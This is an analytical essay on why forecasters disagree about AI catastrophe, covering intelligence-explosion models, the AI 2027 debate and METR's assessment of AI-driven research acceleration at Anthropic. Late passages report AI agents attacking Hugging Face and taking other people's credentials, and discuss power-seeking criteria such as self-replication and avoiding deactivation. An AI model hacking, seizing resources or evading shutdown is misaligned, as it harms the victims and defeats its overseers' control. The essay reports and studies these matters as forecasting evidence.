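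The strict definition of catastrophe does not explain the rest of the disagreement either. When the organisers asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, the two groups' median forecasts were still 32 per cent and 1 per cent.

Much of the remaining disagreement was the old dispute about drives. Sceptics argued that an AI could have any of a vast number of goals and that few of them require getting rid of people. Concerned participants answered that the resources people use would help an AI achieve most goals. Neither side said how to count goals, the difficulty Thorstad and Gallow raised about the power-seeking theorems.

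### Long chains of reasoning

The fourth explanation was that the groups trusted different kinds of argument. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that theories with many steps seldom prove right. The concerned participants gave such theories more weight, and pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large animals to extinction. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether it would be more extraordinary for AI to wipe out humans, who had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, or for humans to survive alongside something much smarter.

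A concerned participant with the alias Teshi gave the clearest account of the difference. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five independent items, each with an even chance, the sceptics' method gives a 3 per cent chance of extinction and the concerned people's gives 97 per cent. Multiplying many probabilities makes any outcome look unlikely, so the result depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default. Hanson's seven steps to doom worked the same way.

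This makes the dispute partly about the burden of proof, which readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated. One suggested that the concerned group had to use long arguments because nobody has built a superhuman AI. Anyone who expects the future to break with the past must explain why, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that this may explain the long arguments but does not make them more reliable. If an argument fails to persuade a group of people with excellent forecasting records, the reader said, that is a strong sign that it is not good enough.

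The reply has some force, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that mostly resolved within two years. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades. A third reader usefully suggested checking whether concerned people also trust long arguments about other subjects, but nobody in the study tested this. If they trust such arguments only about AI, their trust is too narrow to call a worldview.

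### Other reasons the gap might have lasted

The parties shared at least some standards, although the result looks at first like one of Fogelin's deep disagreements. They could state each other's arguments, and they differed over what counts as a good reason. But most participants would have become more worried if METR had found the dangerous abilities, and less worried if it had not. This advance agreement on how a finding should change their views gave them something like Fogelin's record book. They lacked an observation that would come soon and was likely to surprise them.

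Selection probably explains more of the continued disagreement. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. The sceptics had already spent months in a tournament that encouraged people to persuade one another, and still put the risk from AI below 1 per cent. Sceptics whom ordinary argument could move were therefore less likely to be included. Twenty-two people chosen in this way cannot show how a typical researcher or official would respond to eight weeks of discussion.

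Participants also showed signs of social influence. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether experts of its own kind would change their minds, and one sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mainly treated their peers' opinions as a clue to what those peers had learned. That explanation is reasonable, but group loyalty would produce the same answers. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling participants that someone had changed their mind, and why, without revealing which side that person was on.

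The format also had weaknesses. Sceptics did the extra reading and had three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk, but the report describes no equivalent course in forecasting for the concerned group. The sceptics' lack of movement is therefore more informative than that of the concerned group, who also put in far fewer hours. The ten-minute forecasts could be unstable. When the organisers asked how two escalating disasters caused by AI would affect the chance of catastrophe, the concerned group's median answer was that they would raise it to 37 per cent. After an hour's work on nearly the same question, the median was 17 per cent, below the chance of catastrophe the group had started with.

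Single probabilities may also have exaggerated the disagreement. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. With the same knowledge, someone asked how confident to be in rolling a star could say one in six, and someone asked how possible a star is could say four in six. Many participants in the 2023 project called their forecasts speculative, and ranges would have shown how much of the gap came from ignorance, though they could hardly have removed a gap of more than a hundredfold.

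Adversarial collaborations also commonly fail to convert opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34 per cent reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent reported no shift, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas the forecasters could only write questions and wait for the answers.

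### The same dispute on a podcast

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) also looked for the sources of disagreement, but without bringing anyone together. It used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI risk. The September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's argument into premises and sorted these into five types: present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, 9,182 pairs in all.

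| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

A root disagreement is one that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. The guests' root disagreements were less about present facts than their use of facts would suggest, and more about causes and predictions. In a comparison of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, both treated extinction as unacceptable. One root disagreement was whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four other disagreements depended on that one, which made takeoff speed central to much of their argument about controlling AI.

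Koçak and colleagues describe the whole debate as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to think of AI as an artefact whose makers can foresee and control what it does. In six of their arguments, they made LeCun and Zador's point that AI lacks dangerous drives because people, not evolution, design it. Pessimists tend to think of AI as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what its makers foresee, and 14 of their arguments involved a superintelligence with goals that leave no room for people. This summary is helpful, but it is partly the researchers' own interpretation because they matched the two sides' arguments by hand.

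They say the forecasters' project also concluded that these disputes come from causal models and forecasts, not from moral conflict. The two studies are compatible, but they support each other less than this implies. None of the four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues considered was specifically about moral values. The podcast study, in turn, has no category for how much weight a long theoretical argument deserves, which was the forecasters' most basic difference. It would classify two guests who disagreed about that as disagreeing about causes or forecasts.

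The podcast method is much cheaper, and it covers people who would never spend eight weeks with their opponents. It also involves more guesswork, whereas in a live call Blake could have asked Yael directly. About three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated and the models supplied. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 arguments they checked, but they were checking how well the models had extracted the arguments, not whether the models had found the real root of a disagreement.

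### How the forecasts are doing

Some short-range forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, and AI has progressed faster than either group expected. Superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030, but it happened in 2025. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, in the You On AI Field Guide, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to results on AI benchmarks that then occurred. The guide is a secondary source, but the Olympiad forecasts also underestimated AI progress.

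These errors matter more for the sceptics, because their case relied on the idea that change usually takes longer than people expect. The errors do not show that the concerned group is right about extinction, since a person can underestimate how fast AI improves at mathematics and still be right that it will not try to kill anyone.

The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts. In November 2025, commenters on *Introducing LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* objected that the institute had presented some answers as the probabilities of different scenarios, although it had not asked the experts for probabilities. One compared this to confusing a candidate's predicted share of the vote with the chance of winning. A candidate predicted to get 55 per cent of the vote may have an 80 or 90 per cent chance. Anyone could check the objection against the question itself, and the institute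 corrected the wording of its report within days.

Most of the 2023 cruxes will not resolve until 2030, but at least one appears to have resolved already. This crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. The median sceptic had given such a solution a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent, so the sceptics did better on this question.

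Yet neither group had expected this to change their forecasts much. The median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 per cent if AI solved such a problem and at about 24 per cent if it did not, while the median sceptic's forecast would have moved between 0.12 and 0.10 per cent. Participants may have misjudged what would change their forecasts. Concerned participants mostly expected new AI policies to make little difference, but several lowered their forecasts during the project because governments were paying more attention.

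A second question has probably resolved too. Forecasters estimated the chance that a developer would try to disable an AI system that had cost at least 10 million dollars after it showed power-seeking behaviour, defined to include hacking on its own initiative. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company withdrew the model behind most of them, even from its own researchers. Judges would have to decide whether withdrawing a model counts as disabling it. If it does, the concerned group forecast better, with a median of 30 per cent against the sceptics' 5.

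The METR question still appears to be open. Many of the agents in the July attack acquired other people's credentials, which is one way of gaining resources, but the question also requires self-replication and the ability to avoid deactivation. Its wording may also cause trouble. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong summary found the criteria confusing and pointed out that, on one interpretation, a model built for specialised servers would have to do work that takes a team of human engineers.

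A running score from these results would be misleading, because a question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as "yes" at any time but usually as "no" only at the deadline. Early results therefore favour whoever gave higher probabilities, which on most of the questions was the concerned group.

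## The software intelligence explosion, 2025 and 2026: models, dated forecasts and measurement

In 2021 Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task was falling. Yudkowsky doubted that this rate would bear on anything important, but by 2025 other researchers were using a model in which it matters a great deal. The model describes a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms at an accelerating pace while the stock of computer chips stays the same. It uses a single number, *r*, to address the old question of whether each improvement makes the next one too hard to find.

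In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that such an explosion should be taken seriously because feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research.

### How the model works

In this model, software doubles in quality when it can do the same work with half the computing power. Research effort is all the work researchers have done so far, and *r* is how many times quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling research effort doubles quality twice.

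Suppose AI does all the research. Each doubling of quality requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so it takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new work as the doubling before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as much AI, so the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^((1−*r*)/*r*), times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work and takes 0.89 times as long. If *r* is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much work and takes 1.19 times as long.

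The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | About 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | About 6 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | Under 8 months |

In the invented exchange near the start, Ines and Karl agreed on three successive doublings as their test. That was sensible because, in the model, the third doubling takes 2.4 months if *r* is 1.2 and 4.2 months if it is 0.8, so someone who could measure software quality well might tell the two cases apart within a year.

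The model holds *r* constant, although returns must eventually fall as software approaches its physical and mathematical limits. It also leaves out how much more intelligent a system becomes when its software gets twice as efficient. Even so, it gives both sides the kind of explicit returns curve that Yudkowsky asked for in his 2013 report.

### What past research suggests about *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* for fields that have records of both their progress and the work behind it. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI, estimated *r* at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. For computer vision, language models and programs that learn by trial and error, the estimates are very uncertain, with a substantial probability that *r* is above 1. Forethought's later central estimate was 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers every row of the table, from a takeoff lasting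 months to one lasting thousands of years.

A reader of Forethought's work worried that its formal presentation would make such guesses look like evidence. Half of the inputs to one part of the estimate came from asking five employees of AI companies. Better surveys would not solve a second problem, which is that AI companies hired more researchers and bought more chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell from the historical record which produced the progress. If the chips produced most of it, the estimates of *r* overstate the effect of research. Some researchers have therefore proposed experiments that could give one team more chips and another more people.

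Thorstad, the critic of Carlsmith's premises, had argued in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, because they make the extraordinary claim that growth will accelerate for a long time. He thought we should ordinarily expect good ideas to get harder to find. One of his examples was that doubling the density of computer chips at the familiar rate took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

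This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find but poor evidence that *r* is below 1. Over those four decades or so, density doubled roughly 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5 for chips. There was no explosion, because people, not chips, were designing the chips, and the number of those people grew slowly. So a field can have sharply diminishing returns and still have an *r* high enough for an explosion once its product does the research.

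The model does not address Thorstad's second argument. In several fields, performance rises steadily while the resources used grow exponentially. A chess program, for example, gains roughly the same number of rating points each time its computing power doubles. If intelligence works like this, a thousandfold gain in efficiency might produce a fairly modest gain in ability.

The computer scientist and novelist Ramez Naam made a related case in 2014. He thought that a mind of intelligence 2 was probably more than twice as hard to create as one of intelligence 1, so an AI improving itself would slow down rather than take off. In the terms of the model, if the total effort needed grows as the power *k* of intelligence, then *r* is 1/*k*, and Naam's claim is that *k* is above 1. Measurement could refute the claim in this form. One reply is that chip density plainly got harder to increase, yet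 its *k* was about 0.2. Naam could answer that intelligence is not at all like chip density, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence for testing this.

Thorstad seems right that anyone who asserts that an explosion will happen has to prove it. But anyone who asserts that it won't happen has to prove that too, and an estimate of *r* that runs from 0.4 to 3.6 supports neither claim. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky each tried to put the burden of proof on the other. The people arguing over *r* have at least agreed that it is the number either side would have to establish.

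### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

The main objection to the model is that testing ideas takes chips, because researchers test an idea by training an AI model with it. Automated researchers might have a hundred times as many ideas, but in a software intelligence explosion they would have to test them on the same number of chips.

Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a parameter called ρ. If labour *L* and computing power *K* matter equally to begin with, research effort is

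(½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

When ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. With *K* fixed at 1, even unlimited labour cannot raise effort above 2^(−1/ρ). Estimates of ρ for labour and capital elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.22 to −0.15. At −1.22 the ceiling is 1.8, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would less than double the pace of research. At −0.15 the ceiling is about 100, so research could speed up greatly before reaching it.

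Davidson and others replied that those estimates come from industries in which the ratio of workers to machines changed slowly, and nobody knows whether they hold when labour grows a thousandfold. Better researchers would also choose better experiments, run many of them at small scale, and stop the failures early. More efficient software would let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. The sceptics' best answer is that the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale. If the important ideas are like this, small experiments will not find them.

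In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research, using data on four AI companies. They found that labour replaced it easily when they counted all the computing power available for research, but hardly at all when they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Getting opposite answers from the same data is discouraging, but it shows that the disagreement depends on what counts as an experiment, which is more precise than saying "compute is a bottleneck".

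### AI 2027 puts dates on its claims

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published "AI 2027", a scenario that describes the coming years almost month by month. In it, AI makes algorithmic research 50% faster in early 2026, matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors did not all think these dates were the most likely, but they committed to a timeline that readers could check against events, as Christiano had wanted Yudkowsky to do.

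A critic who writes as titotal examined the model behind the dates. In one version of it, AI could do longer and longer tasks, and each doubling in length took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the whole infinite series of doublings takes 45 months. In that version, AI can therefore do tasks of any length within four years, however short the tasks it can do today. Titotal found that changing the starting point hardly changed the forecast, so the evidence about current AI had very little effect on it. An *r* of 1.2 produces a shortening close to 10 per cent, so the simple model with *r* has the same weakness unless somebody adds a limit.

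The AI Futures Project accepted a number of the corrections and built a new model, released in December 2025. The new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that events had moved at about 65 per cent of the pace it had forecast. A commenter pointed out that, in the same exercise, AI's help with AI research, on which the whole forecast depends, had reached only 17 per cent of what the group had predicted.

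Few people in these disputes have tracked their own accuracy so openly. The group published its figures, let a critic criticize the model in detail and publicly revised its dates. It had just lowered its estimate of the quantity that rose sharply the following year.

### A list of agreements

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month that "AI 2027" came out, and their forecast was very different. They expected AI to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology.

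The first exchanges were ordinary argument. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six theses from *AI as Normal Technology*, including that advanced AI would be slow to spread, that there are strict "speed limits" to AI progress, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explained why a middle ground was hard to find, and suggested that people committed to one worldview have trouble understanding another. That sounds like what Fogelin called a deep disagreement.

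The two groups then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. The AI 2027 group expects AI to transform the world within a decade, with progress accelerating rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, while the other group expects gradual, year-on-year improvement. Both nevertheless accepted that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody builds a strong form of artificial general intelligence, and that if somebody did so in the next few years, the result would not be normal. They agreed that AI would matter at least as much as the internet, that alignment was unsolved, and that nobody should put AI in charge of critical systems. They wanted companies to be more open and governments to understand the industry better. They also thought that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and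 that governments should watch for one.

The conditional agreement helps the debate most, because it shows that neither side denies what superintelligence would mean. The remaining question is whether and when anyone will build it. The agreement about secrecy also helps, because people who give very different probabilities to an intelligence explosion can still want the same instruments for detecting one. They can settle on those instruments in a deliberation while their inquiry goes on. As is usual in such documents, some of the statement's items are weak enough for nearly anyone to sign. The two groups also did not name a figure for the pace of AI research that would change either group's mind.

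### METR goes inside Anthropic

METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, defined what would count as a threefold acceleration in AI progress for a pilot study. It took progress to mean growth in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms.

Measurement was harder. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey that asked the company's staff how much AI helped them. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such surveys badly. Anthropic then gave METR much more access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

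Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

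| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central figure | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also warned that the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, that Anthropic's models are nearing the maximum scores on them, and that the link to broader ability is uncertain. AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

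Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted how much depended on models the public cannot use. These internal models made it much harder to argue that there had been one sudden improvement and no change in the underlying rate, as a sceptic still could from the released models alone. Mowshowitz thought that events were now several months ahead of "AI 2027".

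A second METR report two weeks later points in the same direction. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tracked the length at which AI succeeds half the time. That length was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Measurement is getting harder because evaluators need tasks long enough to challenge the models and people to time on them, and both get more expensive with every doubling.

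### Did AI cause the acceleration?

Anthropic's faster progress does not by itself show that AI was improving AI. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues had reported from an expert workshop that some people see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's figure is evidence against the second view only if AI caused the speed-up.

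The strongest alternative explanation came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that began in 2024. Progress at the frontier had roughly doubled its pace once before, in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that speedup to AIs doing research, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of about the same size in late 2025, with a roughly straight trend before and after. So each company had sped up once, and the two doublings had not combined to make the frontier move four times as fast. Perhaps Anthropic had simply got its gains from reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

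Evidence from earlier in the year makes this plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It also offered two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

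Anthropic redacted METR's main reasons for crediting AI, so outsiders cannot weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. Later data may help, because a gain from one new training method should fade once the company has used it up, while a gain from research done by AI should grow as the AI gets better. A further acceleration in 2027, without a new method to explain it, would be strong evidence for METR's interpretation. A steady rate would be harder to interpret, because ideas get harder to find and even a constant pace might require more and more help from AI.

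Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argued that doubters who accept the acceleration but deny that AI caused it must still consider an explosion more likely. If the extra progress did not come from extra research, then research must yield more than people thought. The argument is neat but seems hasty, because a method that works once may raise progress for a year without being much evidence of the returns on the next idea.

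### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI did cause it, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

Cotra's argument has three steps. First, capability comes from algorithms and training compute, and only the algorithms sped up. For total progress to double, algorithmic progress has to triple if each supplied half of past progress, or go 2.5 times as fast if algorithms supplied two-thirds. Second, algorithmic progress needs labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and nobody gets extra chips, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress. Allowing for uncertainty about that speed-up, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3, which requires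 4 to 9 times as much labour. Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labour figure needs to be higher, perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra compared this to a bubble in which researchers live ten days for every day outside. If the effect keeps compounding, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

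The squaring makes this estimate very sensitive to the starting figure. The ends of METR's confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, give about 3 and about 21 times the labour before the final step. The figure of 1.4 for all developers also gives about 3. Cotra says her number is very uncertain. Its agreement with what staff reported is weaker support than it looks, given what METR had said in May about asking them.

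Still, some people had said beforehand what they expected or what such a result would mean to them, which makes it possible to see who was surprised. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to a suggestion that one of Anthropic's models, Mythos, had that effect. It defined "4x" to mean that the company would be just as happy to give up AI if its staff could do four hours' work in every hour. The author thought a gain that large very unlikely, but promised to shorten their timelines radically if they came to believe it. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

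METR's findings led Davidson to think that the full automation of AI research is much closer than he had supposed, but made him only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. To assess whether it would, he splits the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour produces more effective research, and the research produces better AI. METR's results suggest that the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, but they changed his view of the second only a little.

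A shortage of chips would matter at the second stage. Davidson thinks the acceleration rules out the strictest view, on which more labour could hardly speed up research. With ρ at −1.22, the speed-up could not exceed 1.8, and Cotra's figure of 2.5 to 3 is well above that. But METR's figure for all developers implies only 1.6 to 1.8, which is consistent with the strict view. Milder versions remain possible in either case, since the shortage might not begin to matter until research reaches five or ten times the old pace. Anthropic also kept adding chips during the year, whereas a software intelligence explosion is supposed to happen without new ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

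So nobody has yet measured *r* in the conditions the model describes. METR's work makes it much harder to argue that AI contributes little to AI research, but the central question, whether the loop would keep accelerating by itself, is still nearly as open as it was in 2025.

### A threshold that expectations can meet

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the reason. Cotra thought METR's report showed that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe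 from them was low.

Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it said that it had done so. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on the overall rate of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models. A document from the day before said that Anthropic's newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner says both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going.

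A threshold that expectations can meet makes sense for a safety policy, because a company that waits until it has observed a dramatic acceleration may have too little time to respond. Shapira made the same objection to waiting for Hanson's economic data. Such a threshold is less satisfactory for a debate, because outsiders cannot check what a company expects unless it publishes the forecast, whereas they can check an observation, at least in principle. A sceptic who had agreed to concede when Anthropic met its threshold would have good reason to feel cheated.

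### Evidence that only some people may see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers go faster. That is a respectable reason, and anyone who fears a race between companies should probably want the details kept secret, but a company trying to protect its lead would give the same reason.

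Yudkowsky had given a similar reason in 2021 for keeping quiet about how to build general intelligence. METR's arrangement is better than his silence, because an outside group saw the evidence and could freely say what it concluded, whether it had relied on redacted material and, in general terms, what that material was. But readers still have to trust METR's judgment, as METR itself says, and an inquiry needs more than that. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite unsure about them. Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but Anthropic redacted material because it would be valuable to competitors, and a fact can be very valuable to a competitor without being decisive about takeoff.

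Withheld evidence has also supported the opposite conclusion. When Mythos improved faster than the earlier trend, Anthropic said it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". Readers who accept one of these judgments on trust and dismiss the other need a better reason than that it suits their view.

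Anthropic has commercial reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI progress. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It therefore gains if people believe that the loop of AI improving AI is closing. But the same finding would trigger its safety commitments and invite regulation, which gives it a reason to play the finding down. It could also face lawsuits if it misled investors in a filing. A sceptic who says that Anthropic exaggerates for money and a worried critic who says that it hides the danger for money can both point to a real incentive, but neither has thereby shown anything about the rate of progress.

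METR has interests too, and it disclosed several. Anthropic did not pay METR, but METR used the company's models for free. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

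Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena the company. That would let more people see the evidence without helping Anthropic's competitors much, if the committee kept it secret. An easier remedy would be to release evidence after a delay. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish them. If METR kept a sealed copy and released it a year later, most of the details would be too old to help a rival, and everyone could see whether the expectations on which Anthropic declared its threshold met had been accurate.
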